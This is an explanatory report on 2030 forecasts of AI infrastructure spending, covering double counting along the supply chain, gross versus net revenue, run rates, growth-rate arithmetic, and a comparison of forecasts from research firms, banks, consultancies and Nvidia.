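# AI infrastructure forecasts to 2030 and the growth rates they assume

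## What AI infrastructure revenue is and how growth rates are calculated

AI infrastructure is the chips, servers, networks, data centers and power equipment that companies use to train and run AI models. Its largest owners are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI computing, own a smaller share. The two groups' capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and servers, rose from $268 billion in 2024 to $459 billion in 2025 and should reach about $848 billion in 2026. These figures come from the research firm Exponential View, as summarized in Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. Some of that spending would have happened without AI. Exponential View estimates that about $535 billion of the 2026 figure is above the trend from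 before the AI boom.

Banks, consultancies, chipmakers and AI companies publish forecasts of AI infrastructure spending in 2030, and investors rely on them. Forecasters who agree about the market can still publish figures that differ several-fold, because they measure different things. One may count only chip sales while another counts whole data centers, or one may give spending for a single year while another gives the total for five. Comparing forecasts requires matching what they count and the years they cover, then applying the same growth-rate formula to each.

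### Following $100 through the industry

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), divides the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers that own data centers and rent out their capacity, and AI labs that train models and sell access to them. Labs such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, buy most of their computing from cloud providers, so a customer's payment passes through several companies.

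Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law firm pays an AI company $100 to use its model. The AI company pays a cloud provider $50 for computing. The cloud provider spends $30 of that on servers, and the server maker spends $24 on accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations.

| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Cloud provider | $50 | $30 | $20 |
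| Server maker | $30 | $24 | $6 |
| Chip designer | $24 | $0 | $24 |
| Sum | $204 | | $100 |

The four companies' correctly reported revenues add up to $204, but the law firm spent only $100. Using the $204 as the size of "the AI market" counts the chip designer's $24 four times. Counting only what the final customer paid, or only what each company kept, avoids this, and both methods give $100.

National statisticians face the same problem when they measure GDP, and they solve it by counting final uses. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that a consumer's ChatGPT subscription counts toward GDP as consumption, while a carmaker's does not count directly because it is an input to the cars.

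Exponential View applied the same principle to more than 1,000 companies. In its example, a customer pays $100 to Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor passes about $60 to Anthropic or OpenAI, which passes about $30 to a cloud provider. The three companies' receipts add up to $190, but the amounts they keep ($40, $30 and $30) add up to $100. The invented 50% that the AI company above spends on computing is also realistic. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The share was about 58% in the third quarter, based on figures in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Those costs include more than the computing that serves customers, so they do not show the cost of answering a single request.

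Chip designers can take in far more than customers spend on AI, unlike in the invented chain, where the money shrinks at every step as if the cloud provider bought servers out of the law firm's payment. The economist DeLong reports in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Application makers kept $2.5 billion of it, model developers $5 billion and data center operators $22.5 billion. In the same quarter, buyers paid $81.6 billion to Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, and about $15 billion to other chip designers, which together is over three times what customers spent. Cloud providers were buying for demand they expected later, using profits from their other businesses and, increasingly, outside money. Chip sales in a given year therefore reflect those expectations much more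 than what customers are paying now.

Some cloud revenue also comes from the provider's own investments in its customers. Microsoft, for example, has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which spends heavily on Microsoft's cloud. The market researcher IDC (2026) considers it nearly impossible for outsiders to exclude this money, since the companies have no incentive to separate it from other revenue. Counting customers' payments instead of cloud revenue avoids most of this difficulty.

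### One machine, several amounts

Forecasters use at least five quantities, and the word "spending" can refer to nearly all of them:

- Customers' spending is what businesses and consumers pay for AI products.
- AI companies' revenue is what the sellers of models and applications take in. It exceeds customers' spending when one AI company buys from another, as Cursor does from Anthropic.
- Computing rental is what cloud providers charge for the use of their machines, by the hour or under longer contracts.
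- Equipment sales are the revenue of chip designers and server makers.
- Capital expenditure is largely the same purchase of equipment seen from the buyer's side, plus land, buildings, cooling and power.

The same server rack adds different amounts to equipment sales, capital expenditure and computing rental. Carpinelli and colleagues priced a rack with 72 Nvidia GPUs at about $3 million, which counts once toward equipment sales. Deploying it costs about $4.5 million, including the rack, land, buildings, cooling and electrical systems, and that total counts once toward capital expenditure. Major cloud providers quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent, so the rack adds perhaps $8 million to computing rental every year that a customer uses it.

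Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that a fully used rack, which costs only about $0.2 million a year to run, pays for itself in about a year. That estimate is probably too optimistic for the whole industry. It assumes that customers pay quoted prices, though large buyers negotiate their own, and that they rent the rack around the clock. If every rack earned back its cost that fast, data center operators would be collecting far more than $22.5 billion a quarter.

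Capital expenditure also differs from a yearly cost. Accountants spread an asset's price over its useful life, the number of years it is expected to earn money, and deduct part of it from profit each year as depreciation. Exponential View assumes useful lives of six years for chips and 14 for buildings, so about $1 trillion of accumulated AI investment results in about $111 billion of depreciation in 2026. Setting one year's capital expenditure against that year's revenue therefore compares the full price of assets meant to last several years with one year of income.

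### Gross and net revenue

When an AI company sells through a cloud partner, its reported revenue depends on whether it counts sales gross or net. If a customer buys $100 of AI services from a cloud provider's marketplace and the provider takes a cut, gross counting means the AI company records the full $100 as revenue and the cut as an expense, while net counting means it records only its own share as revenue.

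*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic counts revenue gross and keeps to that method in its stock-market filing. OpenAI counts certain partner sales net. US accounting rules allow both methods, as the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The method depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale, which controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivery, or the principal's agent. Two companies with the same business can reach different conclusions about which role they have.

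Switching between net and gross counting changes OpenAI's reported revenue more than Anthropic's. OpenAI's annualized revenue in the fall of 2026 was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would reduce its figure by only 6% to 10%. The share of partner sales that each company keeps probably explains most of the difference. OpenAI keeps about 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend on its models through a cloud partner, according to people who spoke to Semafor. If that held for all such sales, a $20 billion gap would mean customers were spending $25 billion through partners and OpenAI was recording $5 billion of it. This is only a rough estimate because the percentages vary from deal to deal.

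Changing methods partway through a series can create the appearance of growth. A series that starts with OpenAI's $50 billion and continues with the $70 billion shows 40% growth even if sales haven't changed.

### Revenue and run rate

AI companies often publish a run rate (also called "annualized revenue"), which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. Dividing a run rate by 12 gives the approximate monthly revenue behind it, so a run rate of $65 billion means about $5.4 billion a month.

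Run rate and annual revenue are nearly equal for a company with steady sales but far apart for a fast-growing one. You and Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion. Its revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion. The gap was still wide in the fall of 2026. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, multiplied by four, gives about $68 billion, and Sacra estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October. A writer could report $35 billion, $68 billion or $80 billion as "Anthropic's revenue".

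The gap between the past year's revenue and the current run rate can be used to estimate growth. If revenue grows at a steady continuous rate r, the past year's revenue equals the current run rate multiplied by (1 − e^(−r))/r. Exponential View's mid-2026 figures for all generative AI, with double counting removed, were $110 billion over twelve months and a run rate of $175 billion. These give r of about 1.01, so revenue was growing about 2.75-fold a year.

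### The growth rate

The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would take a starting value to an end value over a given number of years:

g = (end / start)^(1/years) − 1

The time that a quantity needs to double at that rate is:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Take spending that grows from $300 billion to $1.2 trillion. The end value is four times the start. Over five years, g is the fifth root of 4, minus 1, or 32% a year. The choice of period changes the answer considerably:

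| Years from start to end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 2 years |
| 5 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 26% | 3 years |

The formula uses the number of yearly steps between the two dates, which is easy to miscount by one. There are five steps from 2025 to 2030, even though the period touches six calendar years. The starting year is called the base year. If a forecaster gives $300 billion as the current level without saying whether that means 2025 or 2026, the implied annual growth rate to 2030 could be 32% (from 2025) or 41% (from 2026).

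Run rates make the choice of base even harder. A hypothetical forecast that Anthropic will have revenue of $200 billion in 2030 would require growth of 113% a year for five years from its actual 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, but only 86% from its $9 billion run rate, which is also labeled "2025". The 86% figure is wrong because a December run rate describes the end of 2025, while a full year's revenue is centered on the middle of 2030. The interval is about four and a half years, which makes the rate about 99%.

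The formula also works for periods shorter than a year, but its results are most misleading there. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by about 36. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, a rate that would multiply it by less than five in a year.

### Recovering a rate from a total

Large dollar figures for AI often cover several years. According to Sacra, Anthropic's November 2026 filing listed about $895.4 billion in commitments to buy and lease computing, with payments running as far as 2045. About $447.5 billion is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the first twelve months. The total is almost 13 times the amount due in those twelve months.

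A cumulative total cannot go into the growth formula as the end value. It has to equal the sum of the yearly amounts:

total = start × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)ⁿ]

Here the start is spending in the base year and n is the number of years in the total. With more than a few years there is no convenient way to isolate g, so one tries values until the sum fits or uses a spreadsheet. Suppose spending was $300 billion in 2025 and a forecaster expects a total of $3 trillion for 2026 through 2030. Growth of 20% a year gives $2.68 trillion, which is too low, and 30% gives $3.53 trillion, which is too high. At 24% the total is $2.99 trillion, and spending in 2030 is about $880 billion. If the $3 trillion also includes 2025, the rate drops to about 20% and spending in 2030 to about $755 billion.

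The growth rate calculated from a cumulative total describes only one of the many spending paths that could produce that total. For example, spending that doubled to $600 billion in 2026 and then stayed flat through 2030 would also add up to $3 trillion. A forecast that gives only the total therefore doesn't show which path the forecaster expects.

### Four questions to ask of any forecast

Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found four sizes in the trade press for "the AI market" in 2025: $37 billion for US companies' spending on generative AI, $100 billion to $135 billion for sellers' combined run rates worldwide, $307 billion for a broader class of AI products, and $1.478 trillion for all AI spending. Each figure is correct for what it covers, though the largest is 40 times the smallest.

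A forecast's growth rate depends on its base year. Capital expenditure is on course to rise 85% between 2025 and 2026, so moving the base from 2025 to 2026 nearly doubles the starting value.

In a forecast to 2030, "2030" may mean the calendar year, the run rate in its last month, or a company's fiscal year, which for Microsoft ends in June.

A forecast of "$3 trillion by 2030" can mean total spending from 2026 through 2030 or spending in 2030 alone. From a base of $300 billion in 2025, the first requires growth of 24% a year and the second 58% a year.

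## Forecasts built from suppliers' sales

Many forecasts of AI infrastructure start from suppliers' sales. Listed suppliers publish their revenue every quarter, which gives analysts a fairly reliable base-year figure, and the largest also tell investors what they expect to sell next. Some analysts add up many vendors' revenue and project the total forward. Others start from Nvidia's sales alone and estimate what buyers must spend on everything around its chips.

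### Adding up vendors' revenue

The analysts at 451 Research, a unit of S&P Global, interview 163 vendors and combine the answers with their own models and with stock analysts' estimates from a database called Visible Alpha. They then check the results against surveys of buyers. According to S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026), this gives revenue of $337 billion in 2025 and about $1.2 trillion in 2030, or growth of 28% a year. The analysts divide the same money by component and by workload:

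| | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By component** | | | |
| Hardware | $298 billion | $946 billion | 26% |
| Software | $19 billion | $72 billion | 31% |
| Rented accelerators | $20 billion | $145 billion | 48% |
| **By workload** | | | |
| Inference (running trained models) | $101 billion | $532 billion | 39% |
| Training and fine-tuning | $127 billion | $336 billion | 21% |
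| Data preparation | $109 billion | $295 billion | 22% |

The forecast excludes land, buildings and power plants. It may count some servers twice, once when sold and again when rented out, because it includes rented accelerators. Removing rentals would have a small effect, lowering growth from 28% to 26% a year.

Inference matters much more, accounting for just over half of the growth in dollars. 451 Research expects it to overtake training in 2027 as companies move from AI trials to agents that run all day. If inference grew only as fast as training, the 2030 total would be about $900 billion and the growth rate about 22%. A forecast that adds up suppliers' sales therefore still includes a guess about how much customers will use AI.

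The 28% is also an average of growth rates that differ a lot from year to year. Steady growth at that rate would produce about $4.1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2030, but S&P Global forecasts $4.8 trillion, so growth must be faster than 28% at first and slower later. The company also expects revenue above $1 trillion in 2029, so growth in 2030 can be at most 16%.

IDC uses a narrower count but gets a similar figure. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) reports spending of $318 billion in 2025, more than double the $153 billion of 2024. Servers made up almost 98% of fourth-quarter spending and storage the rest. IDC expects $487 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2029.

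IDC gives a "five-year" growth rate of about 31% from 2025, but its forecast goes from $318 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2029, which is only four years of growth. At 31% a year, the 2029 figure would be $936 billion, and reaching $1 trillion takes 33% a year. The 31% rate probably runs to 2030, which would put IDC's forecast for that year at about $1.2 trillion, almost the same as 451 Research's. The forecast rises 53% in 2026 and then an average of 27% a year to 2029.

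### What Gartner's $2.4 trillion includes

Gartner, another research firm, forecast in November 2026 that the world would spend $2.4 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, up 53% from 2026. That is twice what 451 Research expects for 2030, but Gartner counts many more things. According to the May edition of the forecast (Gartner, 2026), its category includes AI servers, rented AI computing, networks, AI chips and even devices.

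An older edition from September 2025 shows how much the devices matter. Gartner (2025) listed these amounts for 2025:

| Item | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Smartphones that can run generative AI | $298 billion |
| AI servers | $268 billion |
| AI chips | $209 billion |
| PCs with AI chips | $90 billion |
| Rented AI computing | $18 billion |
| Sum | $884 billion |

Phones and PCs made up 44% of the sum. Most of their buyers would have bought one anyway, and the devices have little to do with data centers. An accelerator inside an AI server also appears to be counted twice, once as a chip and again as part of the server. Servers and rented computing alone come to $286 billion, close to IDC's $318 billion and 451 Research's $337 billion. So the three firms roughly agree on how much the data center part of the market was worth in 2025.

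The $2.4 trillion for 2027 must also include much more than data centers. In October, Gartner put worldwide 2027 spending on all data center systems, AI or not, at $1.366 trillion and spending on all devices at $916 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元，AI基础设施和内存涨价是两大推手* (2026). In August, Gartner (2026) estimated that rented AI computing adds only $66 billion. Even if every data center system and device counted as AI infrastructure, the total would be about $2.35 trillion. This is slightly less than $2.4 trillion, which suggests that Gartner still counts some chips twice, though the figures come from different editions and their definitions may not match exactly.

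AI servers are the best category for comparing Gartner's forecast with those of the other firms. Gartner expects spending on them to rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027, an increase of 81%. Its 2026 figure is only 8% above IDC's, but its 2027 figure is about 55% above what IDC's forecast implies for that year, assuming steady growth after 2026.

Part of this gap comes from timing, since IDC published in April and Gartner seven months later. Another part comes from prices. Gartner attributes some of the growth to the rising cost of memory, which it calls "memflation". 凤凰网科技 reports that memory prices more than doubled over the twelve months to October. Gartner expects the effect to last through 2027. Paying more for the same server raises spending without adding computing capacity. If memory prices then fell, spending could shrink while computing capacity kept growing.

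### Working outward from chip sales

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, a research group inside the bank, uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate the cost of the entire build-out, including buildings and power. It starts from the forecast of Nvidia's sales that Goldman's stock analysts held in March 2026 and assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment. It then prices every accelerator as if it were an Nvidia Rubin chip, which costs $80,500 including its share of the server and draws 3 kilowatts.

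The other inputs determine how much building space and power supply the chips need, and what these cost. A data center needs 20% more electricity than its computing equipment uses, mainly for cooling. Construction costs $15,000 per kilowatt, and new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt. Existing buildings provide 15% of the required space in 2026, rising to 30% in 2031, at no extra cost.

The natural way to combine these inputs gives the following cost for one accelerator in 2026:

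power needed = 3 kW × 1.2 = 3.6 kW

building = 3.6 × $15,000 × 0.85 = $45,900

power supply = 3.6 × $2,500 = $9,000

total = $80,500 + $45,900 + $9,000 = $135,400

Each dollar spent on computing equipment comes with about 68 cents of spending on buildings and power. Since Nvidia receives 75 cents of each computing dollar, each dollar of its data center revenue corresponds to about $2.24 of total investment. Any error in the estimate of Nvidia's sales is multiplied by the same factor in the estimate of total investment.

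Lee and Greenbaum forecast investment of $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, which is growth of about 16% a year. Their total for the six years is $7.6 trillion. Steady 16% growth would give only about $6.9 trillion, so most of the growth in their model comes in the early years, as it does in 451 Research's forecast. The figure for 2030 is probably between $1.4 trillion and $1.6 trillion.

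Nvidia is on track to exceed the estimates behind these figures. In the model, $765 billion implies about $340 billion of Nvidia data center revenue in 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. The company expects $130 billion in the following quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That would bring revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 to about $424 billion, with about $394 billion from data centers if they keep their 93% share.

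The next year makes a bigger difference. Nvidia told investors in November that it expects revenue to grow about 75% in its fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, up from an earlier outlook of 70% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). That growth implies revenue of about $740 billion. With Goldman's ratios, the world would invest about $1.5 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, nearly the amount that Lee and Greenbaum's model reaches in 2031. This calculation is rough, partly because companies pay for buildings a year or more before they install the chips. But it means that either the $7.6 trillion forecast is now too low or spending will hardly grow between 2027 and 2031.

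Lee and Greenbaum call their model a framework for testing assumptions, "not a forecast of future spending". People who quote its $7.6 trillion figure as Goldman's prediction omit this caveat.

### Which assumptions move Goldman's total

Lee and Greenbaum consider the useful life of accelerators the most important assumption. Companies usually expect them to last four to six years, but Nvidia releases a much better generation every year, which may make old chips uneconomic sooner. A hypothetical fleet that costs $1.2 trillion to replace would need $300 billion of new chips a year to stay the same size if chips last four years, and $200 billion if they last six. Over six years, the difference is $600 billion for the same amount of computing.

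However, a chip's useful life doesn't directly enter the arithmetic above, because the model takes chip sales from analysts' estimates. Those estimates already include replacement purchases, but readers can't see how many the analysts assumed. Goldman's published test varies the useful life from three to seven years and shows the effect on yearly depreciation. Lee and Greenbaum note that older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, still rent for enough to suggest a useful life of five to six years or more, though they add that this may only reflect the current shortage of computing.

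A conventional cloud data center cost about $10 million per megawatt to build, while AI data centers now cost $15 million to $20 million. Lee and Greenbaum test a range from $11 million to $19 million. When their inputs are combined as above, moving from $15 million to either end of that range changes the six-year total by roughly $600 billion. Construction may also become a recurring cost, because some developers have found that data centers they designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next chips. A building that a company expected to use for 20 years might need an expensive refit much earlier.

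**Chip mix.** Google, Amazon and others design their own accelerators, which can cost less than Nvidia's. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct costs of its products, which gives its customers a strong reason to look for alternatives. Cheaper chips would lower spending by companies that need a fixed amount of computing, but companies that use more when the price falls might spend the same. Lee and Greenbaum assume something close to the second response, so in their model cheaper chips mostly change who earns the profit.

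Nvidia's share also affects the total because the model divides by it. If the share were 65% instead of 75%, the same Nvidia revenue would imply total spending 15% higher, at about $8.8 trillion over the six years. That holds only if competitors' sales add to Nvidia's. If they replace Nvidia's sales, its revenue and share fall together, and the total may not change.

Shortages of grid connections, transformers and skilled workers can leave companies with chips they can't yet switch on. In Lee and Greenbaum's main case, delays push spending into later years without reducing it. In their worse case, a loop develops: enough projects stall that investors start to doubt the demand for AI and lend less, and companies then cancel projects they could have finished. In May 2026, they thought the industry was closer to the main case, though "the buffer is not wide".

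The total in this model barely changes with the balance between training and inference, the choice between grid power and on-site generators, or the price of memory, though all three are much discussed. Lee and Greenbaum expect memory makers to expand production until prices return to normal, and they find only a modest effect even if the amount of memory per chip is 25% higher or lower than expected. Memory plays a larger role in Gartner's later forecast, at least through 2027. The two views are compatible if the price rise is temporary, but in that case a growth rate that starts or ends in a year of high memory prices will be misleading.

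### Nvidia's $3 trillion to $4 trillion

Nvidia publishes the largest of these supplier-based figures for the end of the decade. In August 2025 its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, told investors that over the next five years Nvidia would grow into "effectively a $3 trillion to $4 trillion AI infrastructure opportunity", as quoted in Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Forecasts $3–$4 Trillion AI Market, Driving Next Wave of Infrastructure*. The sentence does not make clear whether the amount is yearly spending in 2030 or total spending over five years. It also gives no starting value. Hyperscalers and neoclouds spent $459 billion in 2025, by Exponential View's count, and other buyers spent more on top, so $500 billion and $600 billion are both reasonable bases. The implied growth rates are:

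| Reading | From $500 billion in 2025 | From $600 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion in 2030 alone | 43% | 38% |
| $3.5 trillion in 2030 alone | 48% | 42% |
| $4 trillion in 2030 alone | 52% | 46% |
| $3 trillion in total, 2026–2030 | 6% | 0% |
| $3.5 trillion in total, 2026–2030 | 11% | 5% |
| $4 trillion in total, 2026–2030 | 16% | 10% |

If the forecast is for a yearly amount, the choice of base changes the midpoint of the implied growth rates by six percentage points. Reading the forecast as a total instead makes a much larger difference, because it then implies a market that has almost stopped growing rather than a boom.

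Nvidia almost certainly means yearly spending. Huang was describing an opportunity for his company to grow into, and a $3 trillion total would equal five more years of spending at $600 billion a year. At Goldman's ratios, Nvidia's sales and guidance since then correspond to about $2.4 trillion of investment in 2026 and 2027 together. A five-year total of $3 trillion would leave only $600 billion for the following three years, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's newly raised outlook.

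Nvidia's latest guidance makes the yearly figure look less extreme than it did in 2025. From about $1.5 trillion in 2027, investment would have to grow 32% a year to reach $3.5 trillion in 2030. That is still twice the growth rate in Goldman's model, and from a much larger starting amount. The November 2026 guidance covers only the next fiscal year, so it supports only the first part of the increase.

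Nvidia would profit if the forecast came true. By Goldman's ratios, $3.5 trillion of investment in 2030 would include about $1.6 trillion of data center revenue for Nvidia, four times its current level. Nvidia also benefits if people merely believe the forecast, because customers who expect a shortage order earlier, chip manufacturers that expect demand build more capacity, and shareholders who expect growth pay more for the stock. Huang resigned in November 2026, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia's supply agreements run through the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. Such agreements give a company good reason to make long-range estimates carefully, but also to keep others confident.

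Unlike outside analysts, Nvidia knows what its largest customers have ordered and what they say they will need. This information is most useful for forecasting the next year or two, because few customers can know in 2026 how many chips they will buy in 2030.

### What the largest buyers plan to spend

Suppliers sell mostly to hyperscalers, so the buyers' spending plans are a useful check on these forecasts. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft, puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $700 billion, close to double that of earlier years. It puts the AI share at about 75%, or at least $525 billion.

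The $525 billion is close to Exponential View's $535 billion of spending above the pre-boom trend. Exponential View covers more companies than St. Amant and colleagues do, so the match is partly a coincidence. Both figures are well below the $765 billion in Goldman's model.

Most of the difference is probably spending by organizations other than the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers rent many of their data centers from developers, whose construction costs do not appear in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Power companies pay for some of the new generation. Governments, ordinary businesses and Chinese internet companies also buy AI servers. Goldman's model includes all this spending because it starts from chips, whoever buys them. Adding the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to Goldman's figure would count most of the money twice.

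Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* that Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030. This forecast excludes phones and PCs. Spending could reach the $6 trillion total by growing about 17% a year, to almost $1.9 trillion in 2030, or by jumping to $1.5 trillion in 2027 and staying there through 2030. The jump fits Nvidia's guidance for 2027 better than steady growth does.

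Spending has recently grown much faster than any of these averages. By Exponential View's figures, the hyperscalers and neoclouds raised their capital expenditure by 71% in 2025 and are raising it by 85% in 2026. Nvidia's outlook implies another large rise in 2027. The forecasts with growth of 16% to 33% a year therefore all assume a sharp slowdown before 2030. They differ mainly in when growth slows and how high spending gets before then.

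### Shared sources of error

451 Research and IDC both forecast about $1.2 trillion in 2030 (on the likely reading of IDC's growth rate). This agreement is much weaker evidence than their agreement about 2025, because the 2030 forecasts depend on many of the same statements about the future, whereas the 2025 figures measure sales that have already happened.

Hyperscalers tell investors how much they plan to spend. Nvidia bases its own guidance partly on what those customers order, and stock analysts build their estimates of Nvidia's sales around that guidance. Lee and Greenbaum start from such estimates. 451 Research also uses analysts' estimates, and S&P Global acknowledges that vendors' guidance informed its previous forecast. It then raised that forecast by 25%, partly because vendors kept beating their guidance. IDC recommends hyperscalers' spending guidance as the most reliable early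 indicator of demand. Gartner (2026) bases its count of AI providers' spending on capital spending that companies have announced. If Microsoft or Amazon cut its spending plans, all of these forecasts would probably fall within a few months.

A little statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose each forecast has two sources of error: one that all forecasters share, with a typical size of s, and one of its own, with a typical size of t. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then

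√(s² + t²/n)

Suppose, for illustration, that the shared error s is 20% and the separate error t is 10%. A single forecast then has a typical error of 22%. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, so averaging five forecasts lowers the typical error only to 20%, and averaging a hundred would hardly lower it further. If the same 22% came entirely from separate errors, averaging five forecasts would lower it to 10%.

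The forecasts are partly independent of one another. 451 Research surveys businesses that buy AI infrastructure, and their answers could in principle contradict vendors' expectations. But these businesses are still a small part of the market. In IDC's data, the United States accounted for 77% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, mostly because of large data center projects by leading AI platforms. A survey of ordinary companies provides little evidence about whether a handful of hyperscalers will keep raising their budgets.

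## Forecasts built from data center capacity and power

Some forecasters start from the amount of computing the world will need. They estimate the demand for training and running AI models, convert it into the electric power that data centers would draw, and multiply by the cost of building one gigawatt (GW):

investment = gigawatts added × cost per gigawatt + replacement of worn-out equipment

The industry measures data centers in gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million US homes.

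### McKinsey's $7 trillion

McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, published in April 2025, puts worldwide investment in data centers by 2030 at $6.7 trillion, which people often round to $7 trillion. Of this, $1.5 trillion is for ordinary computing and $5.2 trillion for AI. The AI figure is the middle one of three scenarios:

| Demand | AI capacity added, 2025–2030 | Investment | Investment per gigawatt |
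|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
| Middle | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

The cost per gigawatt falls as the scenarios get larger. All three totals fit a fixed $1.1 trillion plus about $33 billion per added gigawatt. According to McKinsey's method notes, reprinted in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), the model replaces accelerators every four years. Data centers that already existed therefore need new chips in every scenario. This would explain most of the fixed amount, so the falling cost per gigawatt probably doesn't reflect economies of scale.

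Spending grows more slowly than capacity. McKinsey's *Data center demands* (2025) projects that AI capacity will grow 3.5-fold between 2025 and 2030, to 156 GW, or 28% a year. Construction spending follows the capacity added each year, which rises from 13 GW to 31 GW, or 19% a year. Dividing the $5.2 trillion of spending in proportion to these annual additions gives about $545 billion in 2025 and $1.3 trillion in 2030.

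McKinsey's gigawatt forecast assumes that companies will use up most of the savings from more efficient AI by training and experimenting more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, had reported cutting the cost of running a model about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If companies used up only half of such savings, the world would need far fewer data centers.

### How much capacity exists already

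Forecasters don't agree on how much AI capacity there was in 2025:

| Forecast | 2025 | End of forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Frank, a property consultancy | 8 GW | 27 GW in 2028 | 50% |
| McKinsey | about 45 GW | 156 GW in 2030 | 28% |
| RAND, a research institute (upper end) | about 21 GW | 327 GW in 2030 | 73% |

IREI's *AI boom to demand $1.6t by 2030* (2026) reports Knight Frank's figures, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports both RAND's forecast and the 21 GW figure. The research group Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of all AI chips sold by 2.5, to cover servers, networks and cooling, and got about 30 GW as of 2025. From that base, reaching McKinsey's 156 GW would require growth of 39% a year instead of 28%.

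### Citi's forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Citigroup estimated that AI would need 55 GW of new capacity by 2030. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $2.8 trillion, half of it in the United States (Singh and Jose, 2025, *Citigroup forecasts Big Tech’s AI spending to cross US$2.8 trillion by 2029*).

A year later, Citi's forecast was several times larger. Citi (2026) expects 19 GW of new AI capacity in 2026, 29 GW in 2027 and 45 GW in 2028, or 93 GW in those three years alone. It expects AI capital expenditure to grow 40% a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $3.8 trillion in 2030. Steady growth at that rate would bring the five-year total to about $10.9 trillion. In March, Citi had forecast $8.9 trillion for the same years, according to East & Partners' *Rapid AI Adoption Lifts Citigroup Capex and Revenue Forecasts* (2026).

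Other analysts are far more cautious about the later years. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that hyperscalers will spend $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from then through 2030. For Citi's forecast to be right as well, everyone else would have to spend about $2.6 trillion in 2030, more than twice as much as the hyperscalers.

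Citi's forecast is in gigawatts, but it still depends on suppliers' expected sales. In a 2025 podcast, Citi explained that its analysts took their colleagues' forecasts of chip demand, used one large supplier's market share to estimate the total number of chips, and calculated how much power those chips would need. A mistake about Nvidia's future sales would therefore affect Citi's capacity forecast much as it affects Goldman's model.

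### BCG's $2.3 trillion

The consultancy BCG forecasts that the market for AI computing will grow 45% a year, from $360 billion in 2025 to about $2.3 trillion in 2030. Belt and Thomas (2026), in *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?*, divide this market into chips, computing rental and the tokens that end users buy, which are the pieces of text that models process.

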